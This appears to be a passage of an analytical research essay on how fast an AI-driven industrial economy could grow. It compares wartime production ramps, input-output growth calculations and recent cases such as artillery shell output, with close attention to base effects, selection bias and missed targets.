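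Those who already had factory jobs worked longer. In Moore's figures, the average factory wage earner's week lengthened from 38.1 hours in 1940 to 45.2 in July 1943, or 19%, while the number of wage earners rose by 58%. Together, these imply an 87% rise in total hours, about a quarter of it from longer weeks.

That increase in labour was as large as most estimates of the increase in output. Over the same period, the full Federal Reserve index rose by 67%, and its revised version by 90%. On either version, the rise came almost entirely from more hours of work, with little or no help from higher output per hour. (The comparison is partly circular, since much of the index is itself based on hours.)

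Factories themselves were an added input. According to Field, government-owned plant equaled 8% of private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50% in 1944. Aircraft plants again show how a fast ramp affects a larger total. The gross value of aircraft facilities rose 34-fold, from $114 million in 1939 to $3.9 billion at the end of 1944. The value of all manufacturing facilities rose by 61%, and aircraft's share of that total rose from 0.3% to 6%.

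These plants added capacity for making weapons, but building them also took resources. Gropman notes that the government put scarce materials, machinery and labour into new plants even at the expense of current production. Harrison reports that Britain and the United States finished some defence plants that could not run for lack of workers or materials. An estimator should therefore count a new factory as output when it is built, but as an input only once it can operate.

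### The same three years by seven measures

Using the same period for every measure removes differences caused by the choice of dates. In this table, the munitions figures are Goldsmith's estimates in billions of dollars at 1944 prices, and hours are in millions per week. The other rows are indexes with 1939 as 100.

| United States | 1940 | 1943 | Rise | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
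| Combat munitions | 1.5 | 38 | 25-fold | 2.94x | 7.7 months |
| Federal Reserve index, revised | 115 | 219 | 1.90-fold | 1.24x | 3.2 years |
| Hours worked in factories | 336 | 628 | 1.87-fold | 1.23x | 3.3 years |
| Federal Reserve index, original | 114 | 190 | 1.67-fold | 1.19x | 4.1 years |
| GNP, wartime estimate | 109 | 179 | 1.64-fold | 1.18x | 4.2 years |
| GNP, 1945 estimate | 108 | 149 | 1.38-fold | 1.11x | 6.5 years |
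| Federal Reserve index without hours-based series | 112 | 136 | 1.21-fold | 1.07x | 10.7 years |

Several of the 1943 figures do not cover the full year. The Federal Reserve and hours figures are for July. This makes little difference, because the 1940 averages they are compared with describe the middle of 1940, almost exactly three years earlier. For the wartime GNP estimate, Moore had data for only the first two quarters of 1943 and extended the trend between them to the middle of the year.

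Measured by doubling time, munitions output grew about six times as fast as the wartime estimate of GNP and 17 times as fast as the index that excludes hours-based series. The munitions figure is the least sensitive to the choice of source. The War Production Board's index of munitions output rose 4.5x between 1941 and 1942, and Goldsmith's figures give 4.4x.

Measured growth depends on which sectors the total includes, as well as on the method. When Moore removes consumer services from the wartime GNP estimate, the 1.64-fold rise becomes 1.81-fold and the doubling time falls from 4.2 years to 3.5, because services such as haircuts, rents and bus rides grew more slowly than goods and military activity. A forecaster who calls the growth of industrial output "economic growth" therefore makes takeoff look faster than GDP would show, even if the industrial index is accurate.

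The two GNP rows differ because of prices. Harrison takes the slower series from a 1945 War Production Board report. Today's official estimates, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, are close to the faster series. In them, real GDP grew by about 18% in 1941, 19% in 1942 and 17% in 1943, a 1.64-fold rise over the three years and a doubling time of 4.2 years.

That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both series are based on the assumption that munitions prices were flat or falling. If those prices rose, the slower series may be more accurate. For an AI forecast, a doubling time of four years is best treated as the fast end of a plausible range, with six or seven years as a reasonable alternative.

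### Countries with less to spare

A country that began the war with fewer idle resources had to supply more of its war production by diverting resources from civilian uses. With Harrison's estimates of net national product, we can compare how much of the extra war spending each country covered through growth.

| | Period | Change in national product | Increase in war spending covered by growth |
|---|---|---|---|
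| United States | 1939–44 | +52% | About two thirds |
| Britain | 1939–43 | +27% | Just over half |
| Germany | 1939–43 | +16% | Up to a third |
| Soviet Union | 1940–42 | −44% | None |

(The percentage changes for the United States and Germany are for gross product.) The fraction of the American increase in war production that growth covered depends on how output is defined. Gropman puts war's share of gross output at less than 2% in 1939 and 40% in 1944. If total output in 1939 was 100, war production rose from about 2 to 61 and all other output fell from 98 to 91, so growth covered nearly nine tenths of the increase. Harrison's estimate of two thirds is stricter because part of gross output only replaces worn-out machines.

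American households lost less than those of the other countries. Harrison finds that total household consumption kept rising, although Higgs estimates that consumption per person fell somewhat between 1941 and 1943. Households mainly went without new cars, houses and other durable goods, and they could make their old ones last longer.

Britain had unemployed workers in 1939 too, but it ran out of them early. Its national product rose by 17% in 1940 and by only 9% over the following three years. Munitions output still tripled in those three years, doubling every 22 months, while the economy grew at a rate that would double it in 24 years. More than half of the increase in war output after 1940 replaced other production.

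By then British planners were close to the limit of displacement. Harrison estimates that each soldier needed about one worker in the defence industries and two more in the civilian economy, making food, clothing and other necessities. Recruiting more soldiers would have left either the soldiers without weapons or the war workers without necessities. A product whose output is growing rapidly therefore stops far short of taking over the whole economy, because its workers still need food, transport and heating.

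The Soviet Union exceeded that limit for a time. Its economy was already at full employment in the late 1930s, so even before the German invasion it could rearm faster only by cutting civilian production, especially household consumption. The invasion then took away much of its territory, workforce and plant. Between 1940 and 1942, munitions output rose 2.3-fold while national product fell by 44%. Harrison's shares imply that non-war output fell by about three quarters.

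Most of the fall in total output was due to the invasion rather than the ramp, so the Soviet case can't show how much other output the ramp alone would have displaced in a fully employed economy. It shows that output of a product can double in under two years while the economy around it collapses. It also shows how displacement can damage the ramp itself. By the end of 1941, steel, coal, electricity and transport had fallen so far behind that they threatened war production. Harrison doubts that the country could have kept up its 1942 level of mobilisation for more than a year. In 1943 war took a smaller share of domestic output, and supplies from abroad, equal to almost a fifth of national product, filled part of the gap.

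### Slack can be used only once

Putting idle people to work raises the level of output, but it can't keep raising it. In 1940 about 47 million Americans had civilian jobs. If the 7.4 million who left unemployment by 1944 had all taken civilian jobs and been as productive as everyone else, output would have risen by 16%. If the whole workforce had then lengthened its week as much as factory workers did, output would have risen by a further 19%, for a total of 37%. This calculation is generous because millions of people joined the armed forces instead, and office and farm work did not expand in the same way.

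A 37% rise spread over three years adds about 11% a year. If the economy also has underlying growth of 3% a year, it grows by 14% a year and seems set to double every five years. Once everyone is working long hours, growth drops back to 3%. A forecaster who extended the growth rate of the first three years to ten years would predict a 3.9-fold rise in output, when the actual rise would be 1.8-fold.

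American growth slowed once the reserves had gone. GNP rose by only 2% in 1944 in the 1945 series, and by about 8% in the modern one, less than half the previous year's rate. In a related argument, Gropman compares the war with an earlier peacetime recovery from a slump. American industrial output rose by 45% between 1941 and 1944, and by 38% between 1921 and 1924. In Gropman's view, the war years stood out more for the conversion of existing industry and the government's spending on new plant than for the growth of total output.

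The aggregation rule suggests that humanoid robots will take some time to affect GDP, even if production keeps growing at its present rate. Denain and Rivière estimate that makers produced 16,000 in 2025 and that output is quadrupling every year. Suppose each robot sells for $30,000 and the world economy produces $120 trillion a year. Humanoids then make up 0.0004% of output, and quadrupling adds about 0.001 percentage points to growth in the first year. Their direct contribution would first exceed one percentage point in the sixth year, when makers would produce 65 million robots. Counting value added instead of sales, or allowing for falling prices, would delay this.

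A robot build-out that began near full employment would also lack the reserve of idle workers that the United States had in 1940. Using American wartime GNP growth as a precedent would then overstate growth early in an AI takeoff, and Britain after 1940 would be a closer match. The American precedent could understate growth later, because robots, unlike munitions, can replace the labour used to build them. If building a robot, including all its parts, takes one person a year, and the robot can then do that person's job, it makes up for the diverted labour within a year of starting work.

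## Checking the result with input–output tables

The wartime record suggests that an industrial economy with many idle workers can grow fast enough to double in roughly four to six and a half years. We can also calculate a growth rate without historical precedent by working out what each industry needs to expand and how fast other industries could supply it. For an economy in which robots do all the work, this method gives a doubling time of about one year.

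### What the tables record

An input–output table records what each industry buys from every other industry in a year. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining used that year. A capital table records the equipment and buildings each industry holds. The calculation needs both, because a smelter uses up its electricity at once but keeps its furnaces for years.

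The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945, according to Binder, he projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. Military planners then used the tables to study how quickly industry could remobilise. Forecasting steel demand was an easier test than forecasting an automated economy, because people still did the work and industry made mostly familiar products.

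### The growth rate of a one-product economy

Suppose an economy makes a single product that can serve as material, machine or robot. It owns $70 of machines, which make $100 of output a year. Production uses up $45 of that output, leaving $55. Wear destroys 8% of the machines each year, worth $5.60, so $49.40 is left to add to the original $70. In symbols, the growth rate is:

g = v ÷ k − d

Here v is the share of output left after intermediate inputs, k is the capital needed per unit of yearly output, and d is the rate of depreciation. With these invented values:

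g = 0.55 ÷ 0.7 − 0.08 = 0.71 a year

New machines start making more machines as soon as they are finished, so g is a continuous rate, equal to the natural logarithm of the annual multiplier. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.71, or just under a year.

The growth rate depends mostly on how much capital is needed for production. Halving k would more than double growth, while machines that never wore out would raise it only from 0.71 to 0.79. Consumption also matters a lot. If households consumed half of the $55, growth would fall to 0.31 a year and output would take 2.2 years to double.

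The number of workers does not appear in the formula, because this economy can make its own.

### Von Neumann's maximum for many industries

In an economy with many industries, the output of each product has to supply other industries, replace worn-out equipment and add to the stock of equipment. With most mixes of industries, some products run short while others pile up. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth rate such an economy can sustain. At that rate every industry grows equally fast, which is possible only when the industries are in certain proportions.

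Balanced growth of this kind avoids the problem of choosing prices. If steel, robots and electricity all double in the same year, total output doubles at any set of prices. But an economy that starts with the wrong mix of industries has to change the mix before it can grow this way.

Suppose an economy has 100 machines, of which 4 build machines and 96 generate electricity. Each builder makes two machines a year and needs the electricity from one generator. The other 92 generators supply households, whose consumption stays fixed. Machines never wear out, and half of the new ones are builders and half are generators.

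| Year | Builders | Generators | Rise in electricity output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 96 | |
| 1 | 8 | 100 | 4% |
| 2 | 16 | 108 | 8% |
| 3 | 32 | 124 | 15% |
| 4 | 64 | 156 | 26% |
| 5 | 128 | 220 | 41% |
| 6 | 256 | 348 | 58% |
| 7 | 512 | 604 | 74% |

A builder and its generator together make two machines a year, so the fastest possible growth is a doubling every year. The number of builders grows at that rate from the start, but electricity output takes about 4.6 years to double because few machines are building others at first. It doubles again in 1.6 years and a third time in 1.2 years.

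Electricity output grows at about 9% a year over the first three years. An observer who looked only at that period would expect output to double in eight years, while one who looked only at the builders would expect it to double in one.

### Binder's results for the United States

Binder applied von Neumann's method to the 2017 American tables, the latest full set, which cover 402 industries. A fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output in about a year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If the economy reinvests only half its output, it doubles every 20 months.

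Each of these figures allows for a different complication. Binder's earlier series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds the complications one after another, and its growth rates imply the following doubling times.

| Allowances, added in turn | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months |
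| Costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 18 months | 14 months |
| Roughly half of output consumed | 36 months | 26 months |

With every allowance included, doubling takes two to three years. The 20-month figure is about twice the doubling time for around-the-clock production before delays, so it probably leaves out the delays. Doubling in one year would require an economy that consumes almost nothing.

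Robots are a small expense in these calculations. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. In the fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. But in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the around-the-clock doubling time rises from 11 months to 18 when robot bodies cost ten times as much and each worker requires ten times as much computing. Growth is still fast in that case, but the difference is large enough to include in a forecast.

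Delays matter more as growth gets faster. If a machine takes τ years to enter service after the economy has made its parts, the machines starting work today come from the smaller economy of τ years ago. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works this out for a one-product economy whose machines don't wear out. If it would grow at 0.71 a year without delays, its actual growth rate satisfies:

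g = 0.71 × e^(−gτ)

A one-year construction delay lengthens the doubling time from 12 months to 18. If better machines doubled the 0.71, the doubling time would fall from 12 months to 6 without the delay, but only from 18 to 12 with it. Once growth is fast, shortening construction helps more than making factories more productive.

The results do not depend on some peculiarity of American industry. With free labour and coarser tables, the doubling time is 1.0 years for France, 1.3 for the United States and 1.8 for Germany. (Binder sets aside the still faster results for Britain, whose capital data appear unreliable, and Ireland, where multinational companies' profit-shifting inflates measured output.)

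### Why electricity and robots grow at such different rates

The United States does not have the mix of industries it would need to double its output every year. Machinery makes up 1.1% of its output today and would make up 17% in the fastest-growing mix. Construction would rise from 5% to 20%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 7%.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how fast the mix could change. It models 71 industries and an imaginary planner who invests for the fastest growth without letting household consumption fall. At first, the planner can use only as much machinery and metal as existing plants can make. Binder uses the output of utilities, mostly electricity, as the best single measure of the economy's size because everything else needs energy.

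| Utilities output | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The first column matches the summary in Binder's later article, in which electricity takes about four years to double and then two more to double again. With around-the-clock production, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3 if new construction takes half a year to start producing and the economy saves half of its output.

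The number of robots grows much faster than electricity output because it starts from almost nothing. When plants run around the clock, it passes 20 million at about year four. If the country started with 20,000 usable robots, that would be a thousandfold rise, or a doubling every five months. With 200,000, the doubling time would be seven months. Electricity output quadruples over nearly the same period, doubling every 23 months on average.

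This is a base effect, and it appears in a model that contains no wartime data. Treating the robot figure as the economy's growth rate makes an AI takeoff look several times too fast. Extending electricity's slow first doubling into later years, when the industries that build machines have caught up, makes takeoff look too slow.

A small start delays growth but does not reduce its eventual speed. In a simpler model of Binder's, investors put a fixed share of GDP each year into a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13% of GDP, roughly the most that Binder thinks possible, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1%, which is 130 times less, it doubles in about twelve years.

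### Weapons and capital goods

A finished bomber, unlike a machine tool, cannot help build more of its kind, so weapons output can keep growing only while the rest of the economy supplies new plants, workers and materials.

Suppose a country has ten machine builders that each make two machines a year, and weapons factories that start with two machines. If all the new machines go to the weapons factories, those factories have 22 machines after one year, 42 after two, 62 after three and 82 after four. Their output rises 11-fold in the first year but by only about a third in the fourth. If the new machines become builders instead, the number of builders triples every year, from 10 to 30, 90, 270 and 810. Weapons output grows faster at first, but its growth rate keeps falling because the factories add the same 20 machines each year.

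American munitions production seems to have grown more like the weapons factories than the builders. It rose by similar amounts in 1942 and 1943, while its annual multiplier fell by more than half. There was some compounding in the industries that supplied it, because machine-tool makers could use new tools to make more tools. But a lathe in a tank factory made tanks, which did not add to the next year's capacity.

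The closest wartime equivalent to an automated economy's growth rate is the growth of the whole stock of factories. The value of American manufacturing facilities rose 61% between 1939 and the end of 1944, which implies a doubling time of seven to eight years, compared with under eight months for munitions between 1940 and 1943. The factory growth rate is too low to use as a precedent for robots, though, because the government wanted weapons and there were not enough people to staff many more plants.

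Wartime machinery production also provides a rough test of the transition in Binder's model, where output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months. Between 1939 and 1942, when orders were urgent and government money was ample, American machine-tool deliveries doubled in value every 13 months. Metalworking as a whole took 28 months to double between 1940 and 1944. Robots might remove the shortage of skilled workers that slowed those industries, but Binder's model assumes a planner who makes no mistakes and starts with a mature automated economy. Binder acknowledges that learning automated construction and redirecting investment could take extra time at the beginning. The wartime figures support adding that time rather than assuming that machinery output could grow rapidly from the start.

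### Can every task be automated?

Economists who expect slower growth mostly reject the assumption of full automation. Jones and Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that output remains constrained by "weak links", tasks that people still perform and that improve slowly. For example, a factory with a thousand robots still stops if it has to wait for one human inspector. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's estimates that output would be about 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

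Binder replies that automation frees workers to do the tasks that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. If one task in four remained, production could double only twice. This also requires that displaced workers can do the remaining tasks. If those tasks take years to learn, workers would run short sooner.

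The main disagreement is therefore about how many tasks remain and how quickly AI takes them over. Input–output tables can't resolve it because they show only what industries buy and own. Jones and Tonetti's objection would matter less if AI took over the last tasks during the first few doublings, as Binder expects, but would be decisive if those tasks remained for decades.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also find fast growth using a different method, a standard growth model in which investment can increase the number of AI workers as well as the amount of capital. If an AI system that replaces one worker costs $15,000, the economy grows by more than 30% a year once it saves at least a fifth of its output, doubling in 2.6 years or less. Investment delays slow this growth only a little. But Erdil and Besiroglu also consider regulation and shortages of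 land, energy and capital, and put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

A forum user who reposted Binder's interview with Moorhouse (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. The objection is fair and applies to any maximum growth rate. Turning a maximum rate into a forecast requires estimating the chance that AI can do all the necessary work and that the machines' owners will choose to reinvest.

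### Fixed techniques, chips and energy

Binder's main calculation also holds techniques fixed, so a ton of steel always takes the same inputs and equipment. This assumption has some support over short periods. In *Structural Change in Production Networks and Economic Growth*, Gaggl, Gorry and vom Lehn (2025) find that the inputs firms use up in production are complements, so one is a poor substitute for another. But they also find that the mix has shifted from goods towards services over time.

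A robot economy would not need offices, and it could use cheap machines that wear out soon, because a growing economy would replace them anyway. It could also return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. According to the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since the 1947 tables, as firms replaced workers with equipment. Together, these changes shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months, before allowing for consumption. Binder is confident about removing offices but much less confident about shorter-lived equipment, so these faster figures are less certain than the one-year estimate.

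Chip production could slow growth. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that doubling advanced semiconductor production every year might be the main difficulty. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, and that an economy can compensate for long lead times by building more capacity, but conceded that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. This is plausible because the capital data cover only about 70 groups of industries. Each detailed industry is assigned its group's average, so the calculation treats a chip plant as no more capital-intensive than other electronics plants.

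Energy could also slow growth, particularly without fossil fuels. Running the economy on solar power with four hours of battery storage lengthens the around-the-clock doubling time from 11 months to 18, at projected 2030 costs and not counting construction delays. Another reader pointed out that four hours is not nearly enough for reliable power. Binder agreed, so the true doubling time with solar is probably longer.

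Readers of Forethought's essay on the industrial explosion raised the related problem of energy payback time, which is how long a solar panel takes to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. If payback takes a year and all the energy goes into making panels, energy output cannot double in less than ln 2 years, or about eight months. One reply was that no law of physics requires payback to take a year, since duckweed, a small water plant that also runs on sunlight, can double in a day or two. Payback time therefore limits growth with today's panels but is weaker evidence about later technology.

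Some readers also asked who would buy so much output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output could therefore double more than three times before demand is likely to run short, even without an arms race.

### Physical output and GDP

Binder avoids GDP because prices would change so much. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Phil Trammell objects more broadly that real GDP "is not a quantity". Whichever measure of takeoff a forecaster prefers, the one-year doubling time cannot be compared directly with the four years or more that American GNP would have taken to double at its wartime growth rate.

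The difference matters most during the transition, when industries grow at very different speeds and any total depends on prices again. Suppose machinery starts at 1% of output and grows tenfold, electricity starts at 2% and doubles, and everything else stays the same. At the starting prices, total output rises by only 11%, even though the economy can now build machines ten times as fast. A GDP forecast based on machinery growth would be far too high for those years, and a forecast of later industrial capacity based on GDP would be too low.

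## Choosing cases: successes, failures and missed targets

Binder's calculation needs no historical precedent, but it assumes a planner who makes no mistakes. To learn how fast real planners have expanded production, a forecaster has to study past programmes, and those that come to mind are usually the successes. A forecaster who chooses cases because they succeeded, and then treats their speed as typical, is selecting on the outcome, which can halve the estimated doubling time even if every figure is correct.

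### How selection shortens the doubling time

Suppose a government starts 20 crash programmes to expand production of different goods. The median programme multiplies its output by 1.5 each year. The natural logarithms of the annual multipliers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, so about two thirds of the programmes have multipliers between 1.0 (no growth) and 2.2. Historians write about the fastest few, and a forecaster later averages the growth rates of those few.

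| Programmes the forecaster keeps | Average annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 1.5x | 20.5 months |
| Fastest ten | 2.0x | 11.7 months |
| Fastest five | 2.4x | 9.3 months |
| Fastest one | 3.2x | 7.2 months |

The distortion grows with the number of forgotten programmes. The best five out of 100 would average about 3.4x and double every seven months. The distortion shrinks if programmes differ less from one another. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the best five out of 20 would average 1.9x and take 13 months to double.

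Political scientists have long warned against studying only successes. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), Barbara Geddes examined the claim that governments speed up economic growth by suppressing trade unions. Scholars who studied a few fast-growing economies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, had found the claim convincing, but Geddes found little sign of the relationship across developing countries in general.

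Choosing a country can have the same effect as choosing a programme. In Goldsmith's figures for 1940 to 1944, munitions output doubled every 10 months in the United States, every 19 in Japan and every 29 to 32 in the Soviet Union, Britain and Germany. The median doubling time was almost three times the American figure, which is the one forecasters usually quote. Part of that gap is a base effect, but the United States also had unusual advantages. Those listed in *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker 2025) include years to prepare before the heaviest fighting, factories out of the enemy's reach, plentiful raw materials and the world's largest reserve of civilian industry to convert. Hacker concludes that the American mobilisation is more useful today as an aspiration than as a model.

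### Epoch AI's six cases

Denain and Rivière list annual multipliers for six cases, before and after a demand shock. The last two columns give the accelerations and doubling times that these multipliers imply.

| Case | Before | After | Acceleration | Doubling time after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.24 | 8 months |
| US tanks | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.74 | 6 months |
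| Soviet tanks | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.45 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber | 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Drones, worldwide | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.19 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells | 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.70 | 16 months |

Their headline finding is an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. Four of the six cases fall within that range, while synthetic rubber is far above it at 4.7 and drones are below it at 1.2. Leaving out those two doesn't change the median of 1.72, but it makes the evidence look more consistent than it is.

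The drone figure also seems to measure the wrong thing. It is labelled as first-person-view drones like Ukraine's. Denain and Rivière write that production of these started in artisan workshops and passed two million a year. If it had grown 1.32x a year, it would have been about 870,000 three years earlier, which is far too many for workshops. World output of all drones has been growing about 1.29x a year, so the row probably includes camera drones and other types. If the workshops made 20,000 in their first year (an invented figure) and the industry made two million three years later, the multiplier would be 4.6x. Both cases outside the headline range would then be above it, and the median acceleration would be about 2.

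Another problem biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Denain and Rivière looked for shocks that forced rapid ramp-ups, which is better than listing the fastest ramps but still excludes shocks after which manufacturers failed to ramp up quickly. Forecasting what usually follows a surge in demand requires those failures too.

The "before" period also differs between cases. American tank production was already growing 2.57x a year in that period, so rearmament had begun. Synthetic rubber and shells started from no growth. The acceleration of 1.74 for tanks is therefore relative to a mobilisation that was already fast, rather than to ordinary peacetime.

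### Carrying an acceleration over to robots

To estimate how a similar shock would affect robot production, Denain and Rivière multiply each robot type's current annual multiplier by the historical acceleration. This assumes that a shock adds the same amount to the logarithm of the multiplier, whatever the product's starting rate. A single historical case fits other rules equally well. American fighter production went from doubling every 37 months to doubling every eight, and a forecaster could apply that change to robots in at least three ways.

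| What carries over from fighters | Robotic arms | Quadrupeds |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 98 months | 10 months |
| Annual multiplier rises 2.24 times | 9 months | 5 months |
| Doubling time becomes 4.6 times shorter | 21 months | 2 months |
| Growth reaches 2.8x a year | 8 months | 8 months |

The two-month figure for quadrupeds is implausible because it implies about 46-fold growth in a year, so that rule probably fails for products already growing fast. We can't tell from the six cases which of the other rules is better. Rubber and shells both started from 1.0x, but one reached 4.65x and the other 1.7x, so the starting rate evidently explains only a small part of the result.

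Denain and Rivière provide a useful check on their own method by estimating humanoid production in two ways. They imagine a shock at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year. If production then accelerated as it did in the historical cases, it would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030, doubling every five to six months. They also work out how many factories and precision gears the makers could add in that time. On this estimate, 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable (doubling every 9 to 12 months) and 5 to 10 million is plausible (doubling every 6 to 8 months). The historical cases gave the faster estimate, as one would expect if they were somewhat better than typical.

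### American aircraft in the First World War

Lists of great production ramps rarely include the first American attempt to build a large air force. According to From Balloons to Drones, a history website, Congress granted $640 million for aircraft in July 1917 after a 40-minute debate. The goal was more than 22,000 planes. The War Department assured Congress that the planes would be at the front by May 1918, according to the Doughboy Foundation's *American Failure*. American industry had built only about 200 aircraft in the preceding years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

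The main combat plane was the DH-4, a British design. Adapting it to American production standards and fitting an American engine both caused delays. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *De Havilland DH-4* puts orders at over 12,000 and deliveries by the end of the war at about 4,850. Only 196 planes reached the front for combat, and the Army bought most of its combat aircraft from Britain and France. The first squadron with American planes, engines and crews flew its first mission on 2 August 1918 (Roads to the Great War, 2022).

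A programme can miss its target badly and still increase production faster than almost any successful one. This programme delivered less than 1% of the planned planes to the front and about 40% of the DH-4s on order. But DH-4 deliveries alone were 24 times the industry's earlier annual output, even assuming it had built all 200 of its earlier aircraft in a single year.

The programme also ended early. Output of planes and engines was rising steeply when the Armistice removed the need for them, and Hacker writes that American mobilisation would have peaked in about 1919 or 1920. Statisticians call such a case censored, because it stopped before anyone could see the full result. The Armistice came only 16 months after the grant. Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year in May 1940, and 16 months later, in September 1941, the United States had not yet entered the war. If the Second World War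 had ended then, the American aircraft programme of the 1940s might also have a reputation for failure.

A fair record of the 1917 programme would include how much it had delivered after 16 months and mark it as unfinished. Leaving the programme out would make fast ramps look normal and an AI takeoff estimate too fast, while counting it as a failed ramp would make the estimate too slow.

### Roosevelt's targets for 1942 and 1943

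Even US aircraft production, the most famous industrial ramp of the Second World War, missed its targets. In January 1942 Roosevelt asked for 60,000 planes that year and 125,000 in 1943.

| | Target | Military planes built | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 60,000 | 47,836 | 80% |
| 1943 | 125,000 | 85,946 | 69% |
| Both years | 185,000 | 133,782 | 72% |

American factories built 19,433 military planes in 1941. To meet the 1943 target, they would have had to double production every nine months. They doubled it every 11 months, which was very fast but left the programme nearly a third short of its target.

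Later comparisons could hide the missed target. Time's *Impossible Job* compared the 171,257 planes built since Pearl Harbor with the 185,000 that Roosevelt had wanted by the end of 1943, and remarked on how close the industry had come. At 1944 production rates, the total would have passed 171,257 only in about May 1944. At the original deadline, it was almost 40,000 lower. If researchers record results after the deadline, many late programmes will appear to have been on time.

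Missing a target is weaker evidence of slow production than missing an honest forecast, because leaders may set targets to motivate people, impress allies or frighten enemies. Hacker writes that Roosevelt's earlier figure of 50,000 seemed at odds with what the armed forces needed and was liable to take resources from guns, bombs and fuel. Time (1942) wrote that the new figures at first seemed "fantastic". A US State Department collection includes a statement, apparently drafted for Roosevelt, that presents the goals "with full conviction".

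Targets can also include conditions that a total leaves out. In the text of the speech published by PBS, 45,000 of the planes for 1942 and 100,000 of those for 1943 were to be combat aircraft. Factories could have come closer to the totals by making light trainers, but that would have left the air forces weaker.

### Synthetic rubber and the shortage before it

At 4.65x a year, synthetic rubber has the highest growth rate in Denain and Rivière's table, but this growth followed a serious failure of planning. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all of America's natural rubber, and the country had effectively no source of its own. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* explains that many people had foreseen the danger. The government could have stockpiled rubber, grown guayule (a desert shrub that contains rubber) or made synthetic rubber. By the time of Pearl Harbor, it had done each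 of these on a very small scale or not at all.

Congress provided $45 million in 1942 for a rubber programme based largely on guayule, but it came too late. Delays in starting to build the synthetic plants also exposed the country to a potential catastrophe. The paper attributes much of the delay to Jesse Jones, a powerful official who relied too heavily on his own judgement. The rubber shortage then damaged productivity in other industries, which a growth rate for synthetic rubber doesn't measure.

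This is selection within a single case, because the government had three ways to prevent a shortage and the table includes only the one that eventually grew quickly. A forecaster asking how fast an economy can replace a missing input should include all three and measure growth from when officials recognised the danger. Otherwise, a late start may even raise the measured growth rate, because production starts from a smaller base and there is more urgency to catch up.

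### Artillery shells since 2022

The best recent test is production of the 155 mm shell, the standard heavy artillery round in the United States and much of Europe. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American factories made about 14,000 a month. The Army aimed for just over 100,000 a month by October 2025, which required growth of 1.7x a year. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) reports the Pentagon inspector general's findings on the plants that make the shells' metal bodies.

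| Plant | Planned monthly output | Output in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Canadian plant | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

The inspector general put American production at 36,000 a month, which matches the output of the two Pennsylvania plants alone. On that figure, production has grown 1.26x a year since the invasion, doubling every three years. With the Canadian plant included, it has grown 1.34x a year, doubling every 28 months.

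Most of the growth came early. Production doubled about every 20 months until the Army announced a rate of 40,000 shells a month. Nearly a year later, in July 2025, Minadeo (2025) reported in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* that output was still at that level. A researcher whose data ended at the announcement would have measured growth of 1.5x a year and missed the stall. Denain and Rivière's 1.7x for American and European shells together implies that European output grew faster, that their data end early, or both.

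Official forecasts would have misled the same researcher. Defense Daily's *DoD On Track To Build 100,000 155mm Artillery Rounds Per Month* reported that the Pentagon expected to reach 100,000 rounds a month by 2025. When the Mesquite plant opened in 2024, the Army secretary was "confident" of reaching that rate by the end of the year (Roaten, *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*). In June 2025 the Army's armaments chief still expected to be only a few months late (Defense One, *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year*, 2025). By July the date had moved to spring 2026. The inspector general's report of July 2026 gave no date for reaching 100,000 (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The Army expected the plants other than Mesquite to reach 71,000 by September.

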